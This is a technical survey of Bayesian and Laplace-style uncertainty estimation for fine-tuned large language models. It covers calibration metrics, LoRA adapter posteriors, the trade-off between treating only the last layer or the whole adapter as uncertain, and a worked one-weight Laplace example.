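# Bayesian and Laplace-style uncertainty estimation for large language models: fitting a distribution over the weights, its cost, and the alternatives

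## Overconfident language models and the idea of a distribution over weights

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Those probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, the point estimate, even though many other settings would have fitted the training data about as well. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over settings and average the model's predictions over it. When the settings give different predictions, the average is less confident. The aim is for the model's confidence to reflect how well the training data determine the answer.

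David MacKay was approximating distributions over the weights of small neural networks in 1992, decades before large language models. The idea has been applied to large language models mostly in fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an already trained model to a particular task, often with a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Fine-tuning on so little data tends to make a model far too confident in its answers.

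### Calibration and how to measure it

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1, where Ŷ is the predicted answer, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. No finite test can check every value of p, so researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

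ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. A score of zero is perfect. The score depends on the number of bins used. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) give this weakness as a reason to prefer other scores.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and it is calculated without bins. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the average.

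AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ordering scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, puts 95% on its chosen option every time, and gets 70 right. All the answers fall in one bin, so the ECE is 95 − 70 = 25 points. Each right answer adds −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 to the total loss and each wrong one adds −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0, so the NLL, which is the average, is about 0.93, nearly all of it from the 30 mistakes. Lowering the confidence to 70% on every question reduces the ECE to zero and the NLL to about 0.61. But the AUROC stays at 0.5, because right and wrong answers still get the same confidence, which doesn't help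 anyone decide which answers to double-check. Temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by one fitted number, can make this kind of correction with very little compute, so a Bayesian method has to offer more than a lower ECE to be worth using.

The opposite failure also occurs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, and then to try to settle them. On the 87 problems left after an audit, its mean stated probability was 0.617, but it settled only nine, a rate of 0.103. The ECE was 0.513. The AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more included four of the nine successes. The forecasts were far too high, but they would still have helped a mathematician decide which problems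 to try first.

### How well calibrated models are now

Pretrained models are mostly well calibrated before they are turned into assistants. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran over 650 evaluations on pretrained and post-trained Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated almost every time, even those with under a billion parameters. When the same models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they became underconfident.

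Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training loss. If a model were right only 60% of the time when it was 70% confident, lowering its confidence on those questions would reduce the loss, and pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. They assume that pretraining makes all of these improvements, which is a fairly mild assumption.

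Post-training (instruction tuning, then learning from human preferences or rewards) often optimises something else, in which case the argument no longer applies. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after post-training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They computed ECE over the probabilities of all four options, whereas most fine-tuning studies use only the probability of the chosen option.

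| Model | Pretrained, ECE (points) | Instruction-tuned | Instruction-tuned, with chat formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Post-training added 13 points on average and the chat format added nearly three more, while accuracy rose. The harm varied widely, and it was worse for the smaller model in each family.

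Outsiders often cannot see a commercial model's token probabilities, so they ask the model to state its confidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, did this with eleven models, including GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and found 88% average confidence against 79% accuracy. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easy science questions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested a newer set of fifteen models. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four kinds of question, while five models scored worse than someone who guesses at random among four options and says "25%" each time. Overconfidence is therefore common but not universal among frontier models. These results are more informative about the size of the problem than about how to fix it, because stated confidence is generated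 text and Bayesian methods work on the underlying probabilities.

### Why fine-tuning on little data makes it worse

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the same loss as pretraining, the NLL of the correct answer, so by the argument above it should preserve calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three Mistral 7B variants and found that the supervised version stayed much better calibrated than one that also had preference training. But the argument holds only while the training loss tracks the loss on new questions, and it stops doing so after many passes over a few hundred examples.

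Guo and colleagues described how image classifiers become overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, it can still lower its loss by raising its confidence. This need not reduce accuracy on new images. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test negative log-likelihood (NLL) rose. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) traced the rise in test NLL entirely to misclassified images. The loss reaches its minimum only when every correct label has probability 1, which would take infinitely large weights. The optimiser therefore keeps enlarging the weights, which makes the network more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones.

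Language models can often answer many of the training questions before fine-tuning begins, and this affects their calibration. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted the training questions of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, by whether Llama 3 8B could already answer them. When the model was trained on the familiar questions, test accuracy leveled off at around 200 steps while confidence kept rising. On unfamiliar questions the two rose together, and confidence ended up better at separating right answers from wrong (AUROC 0.85 against 0.77 at step 600). The problem is likely to grow with stronger models, since they will find more of any training set familiar. Removing familiar questions is not a reliable fix, because removing a quarter of them improved calibration on one dataset and harmed it on another.

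The resulting errors can be large. In *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Winogrande-small, a set of 640 training sentences, each with a gap and two candidate words to fill it. After 5,000 steps of four examples each, about thirty passes over the data, the model was right 67.4% of the time with an ECE of 31.2 points, which implies an average confidence near 99%. Its NLL was 3.15, compared with 0.69 for assigning each candidate a probability of 50%. On BoolQ, a larger and easier set of yes-or-no questions, the ECE was 4.0 points.

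Newer models still have this problem. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) report in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* that fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on Winogrande-small raised accuracy from 51.1% to 76.0% but worsened NLL from 1.66 to 2.61. On a task about evaluating logic circuits, however, fine-tuning more than doubled accuracy and cut NLL from 2.01 to 0.29, so the problem can be avoided when the model has a lot to learn from the task. The effect also depends on how confidence is measured. *Confident in a Confidence Score*, a 2026 study of fine-tuned BART and Llama 3.1 models, links fine-tuning to overconfidence in scores based on token probabilities and to underconfidence in scores based on the consistency of repeated outputs.

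### Bayes' rule for weights

Thirty passes over 640 sentences produce one very definite weight setting, which the 640 sentences did not single out. Bayes' rule says how much credit each setting deserves. Write θ for the weights and D for the training data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The weight posterior p(θ | D) is the probability of a setting of the weights θ given the training data D. It is proportional to the likelihood p(D | θ), the probability those weights give to the training answers, times the prior p(θ), the probability of the setting before any data. Dividing by p(D) makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing p(D) would mean summing over every possible setting of the weights, which is infeasible for a network of any size, so all practical methods approximate the posterior. A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) around the weights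 that training found. A variational method learns the centre and spread of the distribution during training.

The usual prior is itself a Gaussian centred on zero:

p(θ) = N(0, λ⁻¹I)

Under this prior, each weight is independently likely to lie near zero, with variance 1/λ. The number λ is the prior precision, and a large λ means a strong assumption that weights are small. The most probable weights under the posterior maximise ln p(D | θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖², where the second term is weight decay, the penalty on large weights that is standard in ordinary training. Papers call this point estimate MAP (maximum a posteriori), or MLE (maximum likelihood estimate) if there is no penalty.

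To answer a new question x, a Bayesian model weighs the prediction of every setting by its posterior probability. In practice it draws S settings θ₁, …, θ_S from the posterior and averages their output probabilities:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, θₛ)

The predictive average is the mean of the probabilities an answer gets across several draws of the weights from the approximate posterior. Samplawski and colleagues use ten draws. If three draws give an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.30, the average is 0.73, whereas a point estimate might have returned 0.99. Averaging helps only if the draws disagree where the model is likely to be wrong. If the approximate posterior is too narrow, or if every setting of the weights that fits the data makes the same mistake, the average repeats the mistake with the same confidence.

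### Two reasons to be unsure

Disagreement between draws reflects epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. For example, a model may be uncertain about the year an obscure village opened its first library because its training text hardly mentioned the village, and more data would fix that. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the answer itself. A model asked to name a fruit may spread its probability over apple, pear and mango because all of them are good answers, and no amount of data will make one of them the only correct answer.

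A single probability cannot show whether the uncertainty is epistemic. Suppose two draws of the weights from the posterior both give an answer a probability of 0.5, while on another question one draw gives 0.95 and the other 0.05. The average prediction is 0.5 for both questions, but the draws disagree only on the second, so only the second has epistemic uncertainty. A point estimate has only one set of weights, so there is no disagreement to measure.

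Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, think the twofold division is too crude for text generation. They would instead sort uncertainty by whether it comes from the prompt, the weights, the token probabilities or the procedure that picks tokens. In their scheme, a weight posterior covers uncertainty from the weights directly and the other sources at best indirectly. For example, an ambiguous prompt stays ambiguous under every setting of the weights.

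### How LoRA made weight posteriors practical

Before 2023, most attempts at Bayesian language models applied the method during pretraining, and they did not catch on. Yang and colleagues suggest this was because the method required a lot of computation and offered little benefit, since pretrained models already have vast datasets and tolerable calibration. In fine-tuning, data is scarce, calibration is poor, and the training that a Bayesian method adds to requires far less computation.

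There remained the number of weights, which low-rank adaptation (LoRA) brought down. LoRA freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction to it, the adapter:

W = W₀ + BA

For a square matrix of width 4,096 and an adapter of rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The full matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter holds 65,536, or one for every 256 in the full matrix. Across all of Llama 2 7B, Yang and colleagues had to fit a distribution over roughly 6 million adapter weights instead of 7 billion model weights. LoRA was already the common way to fine-tune large models with limited computing resources, so a Bayesian version could work with software people already used.

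The prior also gains a concrete meaning. When BA is zero, the model is exactly the pretrained one, so a prior centred on zero expresses how far fine-tuning might plausibly move it. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, calculate that if every entry of B and A has standard deviation σ, each entry of BA has variance rσ⁴ at rank r, ignoring a fixed scaling factor that LoRA software applies. With r = 8 and σ = 0.1, the typical change to a weight is about 0.03, and raising the rank to 32 with the same σ doubles it. They also object that practitioners normally choose σ by looking at the fine-tuned model, even though a prior is meant to describe expectations before seeing the data.

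Even for an adapter with six million weights, a Gaussian posterior that keeps every correlation between weights needs a covariance matrix of 6 million by 6 million. That is about 36 trillion entries, or about 144 terabytes at four bytes each. Fitting a posterior over an adapter therefore requires simplifying the matrix or treating fewer of the weights as uncertain.

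## Choosing which part of the model to treat as uncertain

A full covariance matrix for an adapter needs 144 terabytes, far more than any GPU can hold. The matrix for all 7 billion weights of Llama 2 7B would have 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and take up about 196 million terabytes, over a million times as much, because storage grows with the square of the number of uncertain weights. A Bayesian method therefore must first choose which weights get a distribution. The rest stay at their trained values, as though the data had determined them exactly.

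Dropping some of the correlations makes the matrix smaller. A method that drops them all stores one variance per weight, which takes 24 megabytes for the adapter and 28 gigabytes for the whole model. A method could also keep the correlations within each adapter matrix and drop those between matrices. One matrix of 8 × 4,096 weights then needs about 1.07 billion entries, or 4.3 gigabytes, and adapters on the queries and values of all 32 layers contain 128 such matrices. The last layer of a classifier needs much less memory. With 4,096 inputs, it needs 16.8 million entries per answer option, or 67 megabytes, so a method can keep every correlation among the weights for one option.

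All of these choices require access to the model's weights. A Laplace approximation uses gradients with respect to the uncertain weights, and a variational method changes the training. Even a last-layer method needs the features, which are the numbers that reach the final layer. Customers of a closed model get only text and sometimes a few token probabilities, so they can't use any of these methods. The company that owns the model could, but most of the published evidence comes from open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

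### All the weights

Fitting a distribution over all the weights is the most direct way to apply Bayes' rule, and it accounts for uncertainty in every weight. Researchers tried this on transformers well before adapters became common. It did not spread, partly because of its cost and because pretrained models are already well calibrated, but also because it worked poorly.

In *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers* (2021), Tristan Cinquin, Alexander Immer and colleagues tried several kinds of approximate posterior over transformer weights, and none worked well. The prior was at least part of the cause, and they found it very hard to construct a better one. They suggested this was because the link between a transformer's weights and its predictions is too complicated for a simple prior on the weights to imply sensible predictions.

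Attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens, shows why it is hard to judge a prior over the weights from its standard deviation σ. For each pair of tokens, the model multiplies a query vector by a key vector to get a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one. Queries and keys both come from weight matrices, so doubling σ for those matrices makes a typical score four times as large. If two tokens' scores differ by 1, one gets about 2.7 times as much attention as the other, and if they differ by 4, it gets about 55 times as much. A modest change to the prior can therefore turn fairly even attention into attention on a single token.

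A posterior over all the weights of a pretrained model should reflect the pretraining data, which people outside the developer rarely have. They can centre the prior on the pretrained weights instead, but then they have to specify how far each of, say, 7 billion weights might plausibly move. Memory is also a problem, even if the posterior ignores correlations between weights. Yang and colleagues note that a standard optimiser stores two running averages for each weight it trains, which triples the memory. Learning a spread for every weight doubles the total, to 42 billion numbers for a 7-billion-weight model, or 168 gigabytes at four bytes each.

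### Attention

Some researchers have made the attention weights random and left the weight matrices fixed. The model computes attention weights afresh for every input rather than storing them as parameters.

Xinjie Fan, Shujian Zhang and colleagues made attention weights random in *Bayesian Attention Modules* (2020). For each token, their method draws positive random numbers from a distribution whose parameters depend on the usual query-key scores. It then divides the numbers by their sum, so they add up to one like ordinary attention weights. Each draw is a smooth function of the parameters and some independent noise, which lets gradient training adjust the parameters. A penalty keeps the learned distribution close to a prior that also depends on the input. The method improved on ordinary attention in graph classification, visual question answering, image captioning, translation and language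 understanding.

Wenlong Chen and Yingzhen Li put the uncertainty one step later, in the output of attention, in their 2023 paper *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes*. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions. Its kernel measures how similar two inputs are, which determines how strongly the function's values at those inputs are correlated. The mean prediction of a Gaussian process is a sum weighted by similarity, which is also roughly what attention computes. Chen and Li replaced the query-key score with a symmetric kernel, so that each attention output has a variance as well as a mean. Exact Gaussian processes require far more computation as the number of points grows, so they used a sparse version that summarises the points with a smaller set. On text, images and graphs, accuracy stayed competitive, while calibration improved on familiar data and the models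 were more robust to unfamiliar data.

Yang and colleagues object to treating attention weights as random because there are so many of them. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and a sequence of 30 tokens has 30² = 900 attention weights per head. For 1,000 training sequences, there are 32 × 32 × 900 × 1,000, or about 920 million, unknowns, compared with 6 million for the adapter. (Their printed formula uses 30 sequences instead of 1,000, but their total of about one billion is right.) The number grows with the square of the sequence length, so sequences of 300 tokens would have a hundred times as many.

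The count somewhat overstates the burden, because Fan's method computes the distributions from the input instead of storing a billion of them. A more serious drawback for anyone fine-tuning an existing model is that both methods change how attention works. Chen and Li's symmetric kernel does not match the separate queries and keys that a pretrained language model has learned, so the model would need further training to use it. A posterior over adapter weights does not change the architecture, and with a Laplace approximation the training stays the same too.

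### The adapter

Most work on Bayesian fine-tuning puts the distribution over the LoRA adapter. This leaves out uncertainty about the pretrained weights, which stay fixed in every draw. If the pretrained model is confidently wrong about something the fine-tuning data doesn't cover, predictions from different draws will differ only as far as random changes to the adapter happen to alter them.

A method doesn't have to treat every layer of the adapter as uncertain. Yang and colleagues applied their Laplace approximation to 8, 16, 24 or all 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and tested each version on six question sets. The average ECE was 5.3 points with 8 layers, 4.3 with 16, 4.3 with 24 and 5.1 with all 32. NLL also tended to improve between 8 and 16 layers and then level off. The pattern varied by dataset. On ARC-Challenge, which has hard school science questions, ECE was 3.6 with 8 layers and 7.4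 with all 32. They saw no conclusive trend, but on these figures, half the layers would have done as well as all of them. It is unclear which half they used, because their text describes the chosen layers as both the "first" and the "top" ones.

### The last layer

If only the last layer is uncertain, the model runs once per question, and drawing new last-layer weights afterwards takes almost no computation. The logits (the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) are also an exactly linear function of those weights, so linearising the prediction introduces no error. The drawback is that the features stay fixed, so if the earlier layers give two different questions nearly identical features, a last-layer posterior must assign both about the same uncertainty.

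Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared linearising the whole network with linearising only its last layer, both in theory and in experiments. A linearised network with a Gaussian prior is a Gaussian process, so the two can be compared through their kernels, which measure the similarity of two inputs. The last-layer kernel is the dot product of the inputs' final features, while the whole-network kernel is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to all the weights.

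They judged each kernel by its Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the training data. A lower value is better. For n training targets y and a prior mean of zero,

F = (λ/2) yᵀ(K + λτI)⁻¹y + ½ ln det(K + λτI) − (n/2) ln(λ/2π)

where K holds the kernel's value for every pair of training inputs, λ is the prior precision and τ is the noise variance. The first term is large when the kernel fits the targets badly. The second penalises a kernel flexible enough to fit almost anything.

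Wilson and colleagues derived how F behaves as the dataset and the network's width grow together. When the network is much wider than the dataset, both kernels reach the same lowest possible value of F, about 1.42 per example, if λ is chosen well. The whole network has an advantage only when there is far more data than width. Fine-tuning on small datasets doesn't meet that condition, since Winogrande-small has 640 examples and Llama 2 7B has 4,096 final features.

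The theory assumes fully connected networks with random, untrained weights and training targets that are pure noise. A pretrained transformer is very different. Wilson and colleagues partly addressed this by training small networks and tracking their free energy, F. In the data-heavy case, the last layer started with a much higher free energy than the whole network but had a lower one by the end of training.

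Their experiments support this more directly. Treating only the last layer as uncertain gave a lower average NLL than treating the whole network as uncertain on seven of nine standard regression datasets. They also tested eight combinations of image classifier and dataset, measuring how well the variance between draws separated right answers from wrong ones and familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Neither version was consistently better, and the average relative differences were below 2%, though individual results varied more. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the last layer scored an AUROC of 0.826 for separating right answers from wrong ones, and the whole network scored 0.770. For detecting unfamiliar images, a small network trained on pictures of clothing scored 0.946 with all its layers treated as uncertain and 0.887 with only the last.

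The only language model they tested was GPT-2, a 124-million-weight model from 2019, fine-tuned to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They drew weights by starting from random points around the trained ones and running gradient descent until the linearised model matched the original model's outputs on the training reviews. The draws therefore differ mainly in directions that the training reviews do not determine. They then used the variance between draws to separate right answers from wrong ones. Over five runs, this gave an AUROC of 0.842 ± 0.015 when they sampled the whole network's weights and 0.823 ± 0.025 when they sampled only the last layer's, which took about a tenth of the time.

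Wilson and colleagues report no statistical difference between the two, but with five runs and this much spread, the data are compatible with anything from a tiny advantage for the last layer to a deficit of about 0.05. The source of the variation among the last-layer draws is another complication. With 768 final features in GPT-2 and 25,000 training reviews, gradient descent run to the end would bring all the draws to the same weights, except in directions where the features are redundant. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that many of these directions are only nearly redundant, and they rely on stopping early, so part of the variance in such a case depends on when training stops.

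### Why Yang's last layer did so much worse

On Winogrande-small, Yang and colleagues got an ECE of 22.8 points with a last-layer posterior and 2.1 with a posterior over the whole adapter. Yang's and Wilson's groups mean different things by "last layer", so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

For Wilson and colleagues it is the complete final weight matrix, so a draw can change how the model uses every feature. Yang and colleagues kept the pretrained output matrix fixed and made only its adapter uncertain. A small change to that adapter alters the logits by

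ΔB·A·h + B·ΔA·h

where h is the vector of 4,096 features. In the first term, A reduces the features to eight numbers before ΔB can act on them. The second term uses all the features but is multiplied by B, which LoRA sets to zero at the start and which may still be small after a short fine-tuning run. Both terms leave the adapter less room to express uncertainty than a distribution over the complete matrix would.

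How Yang and colleagues set the prior precision made an even larger difference. In their main experiment, they chose it by maximising the model evidence, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. In a second experiment, they held out a fifth of the training data and chose the prior precision that gave the lowest NLL on that fifth. The table gives the ECE in points for both methods.

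| Question set | Last layer, evidence | Whole adapter, evidence | Last layer, held-out data | Whole adapter, held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 22.8 | 2.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| Winogrande-medium | 22.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.2 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 11.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 15.8 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Average | 15.8 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

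With held-out data, the average gap shrinks from 10.7 points to 0.6, and the last layer does better on three of the six sets. The whole adapter still has a lower NLL on all six, by 0.01 to 0.08. The experiments also differ in their training data and stopping points, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large shift.

The same reversal occurred on unfamiliar questions. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on OpenBookQA and tested it on computer science, engineering, law and health. The whole adapter was better calibrated on all four subjects when they used the evidence, but the last layer was better on all four when they used held-out data, with an ECE on law of 15.7 against 23.9 for the whole adapter.

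Yang and colleagues explain the difference by how much the logits vary between draws. Tuning with the evidence makes a last-layer posterior very narrow, so it barely changes the model's confidence. Tuning on held-out data can widen it until the confidence is about right. They regard this as reasonable in practice but doubt that the widened posterior reflects the true one, because when they made the whole adapter uncertain, almost all the variation in the logits came from the earlier layers.

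Wilson and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite from their results, that epistemic uncertainty lies in how a network uses its features and not in the features themselves, but their experiments do not establish this. A last-layer posterior can rank answers as well as a full one even if the earlier layers contribute most of the variance, as long as the two posteriors have high variance on the same questions. Their GPT-2 test also measured only ranking, so it could not have detected the kind of failure Yang and colleagues found, in which the spread was far too small.

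With held-out data, then, setting the width of the posterior well matters much more than choosing between the last layer and the whole adapter, and the last layer takes less compute. Without held-out data, the whole adapter is the safer choice. Results on Mistral 7B, a newer model, are a reason for some caution about both. On Winogrande-small the two versions were close, with an ECE of 10.2 for the last layer and 8.2 for the whole adapter. On the two ARC sets, both had a higher ECE than the point estimate but a lower NLL. The most likely explanation is that they made the model underconfident.

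### Learning the last layer's distribution during training

A last-layer posterior fitted after training can only use the features that ordinary fine-tuning produced. Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, instead train the features and the last layer's distribution together. Each answer option c has a weight vector with mean μ_c and a full covariance S_c. For features φ, the option's logit has mean μ_cᵀφ and variance φᵀS_cφ.

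Variational training rewards the expected log-probability of the right answers and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the prior. The expectation has no exact formula here, so Xiang and colleagues use a lower bound that does. For an example whose right answer is y, it is

μ_yᵀφ − ln Σ_c exp(μ_cᵀφ + ½φᵀS_cφ)

Variance increases the sum and so lowers the bound. Training therefore shrinks the variance along feature directions that the examples use, while the penalty keeps it close to the prior's variance in other directions. As a result, the logits vary more for questions with unusual features. With this formula, the method also doesn't need to sample weights during training. In a check on Winogrande-small, the formula's value differed from a 50-sample estimate by 8.27 at the start and by less than 0.35 from step 50 onwards.

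Xiang and colleagues also replace the ordinary adapter. They argue that LoRA updates tend to collapse towards a single direction whatever their nominal rank, and that this pushes different inputs towards similar features. Their adapter has the form UΛVᵀ, where U and V each have orthogonal columns, so the update can keep using several directions. The argument is weaker than it looks, because the frozen pretrained matrix keeps its full range of directions even if the update uses only one. But when they combined the same variational last layer with several kinds of adapter on Llama 2 7B, theirs had the best accuracy, ECE and NLL on Winogrande-small.

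After training, an optional Laplace step replaces the learned covariance with one based on the curvature of the loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average ECE over six question sets was 5.5 points without this step and 3.4 with it. Xiang and colleagues credit the variational training with most of the improvement in calibration and call the Laplace step a refinement. The step was more important than that on the Winogrande sets, where it cut the ECE from 8.2 to 3.9 and from 8.8 to 3.8. Variational training alone beat a last-layer Laplace approximation on four of the six sets, although the paper says it did so on all of them.

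Their results include two more comparisons between the last layer and all layers. TFB, a method that adds noise to an already trained adapter, had an average ECE of 7.0 with noise only in the last layer and 4.7 with noise throughout. For Laplace approximations on their own adapter, the average was 7.6 for the last layer and 7.0 for all layers, and the last layer did better on three of the six datasets. The Laplace result doesn't fit well with their description of the last-layer version as substantially worse. They list a diagonal covariance and a prior precision fixed at 1 for Laplace, so tuning might have improved both versions.

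### Experts and routers

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain a set of separate subnetworks, the experts, and a small router that scores each expert for every token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. The experts are another natural place for a posterior, because each one is a separate block of weights.

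*Bayesian Mixture of Experts For Large Language Models* (Dialameh, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) fits a Laplace approximation to the second of the two weight matrices in each expert. It keeps the first matrix and the routers fixed and treats the experts as independent. An expert's curvature comes only from the training tokens that the router sent to it, so an expert that received few tokens has a wide posterior, close to the prior. Questions that use rarely trained experts should therefore get more uncertain answers. This is a sensible property, and an adapter shared by all inputs does not have it in the same form.

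Dialameh and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid adding adapter weights. It is doubtful that this saves anything, because they fine-tune the experts, which make up most of a typical mixture-of-experts model. The covariance also needs heavier compression than it would for an adapter, because both dimensions of an expert's matrix are large, while an adapter matrix has one small dimension.

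They report lower ECE than a Laplace approximation over adapters on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE-16B, but the comparison is unreliable. Their accuracy, ECE and NLL for ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen1.5-MoE match, to the last digit, those that Yang and colleagues published for Llama 2 7B on all five question sets that the papers share. Two different models would not produce identical results. On Winogrande-small, the new method's ECE of 3.1 is lower than the 5.2 their table gives for the Laplace approximation, but higher than the 2.1 that Yang and colleagues had reported for it.

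One experiment by Dialameh and colleagues does not depend on those baselines. They fine-tuned models on OpenBookQA and left one quarter of the layers out of the posterior at a time. On Qwen1.5-MoE, the ECE was 13.5 points without the earliest quarter, 9.6 and 7.9 without the two middle quarters, and 6.6 without the last, compared with 5.8 when every layer was included. The order was the same on DeepSeekMoE. If the results are sound, they agree with Yang's finding that most of the uncertainty comes from earlier layers, and they are evidence against treating only the last layer as uncertain.

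Dialameh and colleagues do not treat the routers as uncertain and leave this for future research. Storing a distribution over the routers would be feasible, because a router for 64 experts in a model of width 2,048 has only about 131,000 weights per layer, far fewer than the experts it chooses between. But a tiny change in the router's scores can replace one expert with another, which makes the layer's output jump. Linearised prediction would miss these jumps because it relies on outputs changing smoothly with the weights. Prediction would instead require drawing router weights from the posterior and running the model again for each draw.

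## Fitting a Laplace approximation to a fine-tuned adapter

Laplace-LoRA, the method of Yang and colleagues, starts after ordinary fine-tuning. It keeps the trained adapter weights, measures how sharply the training loss curves around them, and uses that curvature to fit a Gaussian over the weights. The Gaussian is narrower in directions where the loss rises more steeply.

### A Gaussian from the curvature of the loss

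Call the trained weights θ*. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

L(θ) = ln p(D | θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖²

and a second-order Taylor expansion around θ* approximates it by

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*) − ½(θ − θ*)ᵀ(H + λI)(θ − θ*)

Here g is the gradient of L at θ*, and H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the training loss −ln p(D | θ). If θ* is exactly at a maximum of L, g is zero and only the quadratic term remains. The exponential of a negative quadratic is a Gaussian, here with mean θ* and covariance (H + λI)⁻¹.

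The Hessian of a neural network can be negative in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Yang and colleagues therefore replace it with the Fisher information matrix:

F = Σₙ E_{y ~ p(y | xₙ, θ*)} [∇ln p(y | xₙ, θ*) ∇ln p(y | xₙ, θ*)ᵀ]

For each training question xₙ, this means taking the gradient of every possible answer's log-probability, multiplying it by its own transpose, and averaging over the answers with the model's own probabilities. The correct answer plays no part. F is a sum of squares, so it is never negative in any direction, and the approximate posterior always exists:

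p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ*, Σ), with Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

Samplawski and colleagues give the covariance in the same form. (Anyone checking this against Yang's paper should know that its printed formulas have a sign error in the covariance and lack a logarithm in F.)

With two answer options, a question's contribution to the Fisher matrix F is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for one of them. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. If an overconfident model is almost certain about every training question, F therefore adds hardly any curvature, so the posterior is close to the prior and its width depends almost entirely on the choice of λ.

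### An example with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts a positive answer with probability sigmoid(wx), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The training data are ten observations at x = 1, nine of them positive. The prior precision is 1.

The log posterior is 9 ln sigmoid(w) + ln(1 − sigmoid(w)) − w²/2, and its slope, 9 − 10 sigmoid(w) − w, is zero at w ≈ 1.24. At that weight, the model assigns a probability of 0.776 to a positive answer at x = 1. Without the prior, the probability would be 0.9. The Fisher information is 10 × 0.776 × 0.224 ≈ 1.74, so the variance of w is 1/(1.74 + 1) ≈ 0.365.

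For a new input x, the logit wx has mean m = 1.24x and variance v = 0.365x². There is no exact formula for the average of a sigmoid over a Gaussian, but the probit approximation is close:

p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

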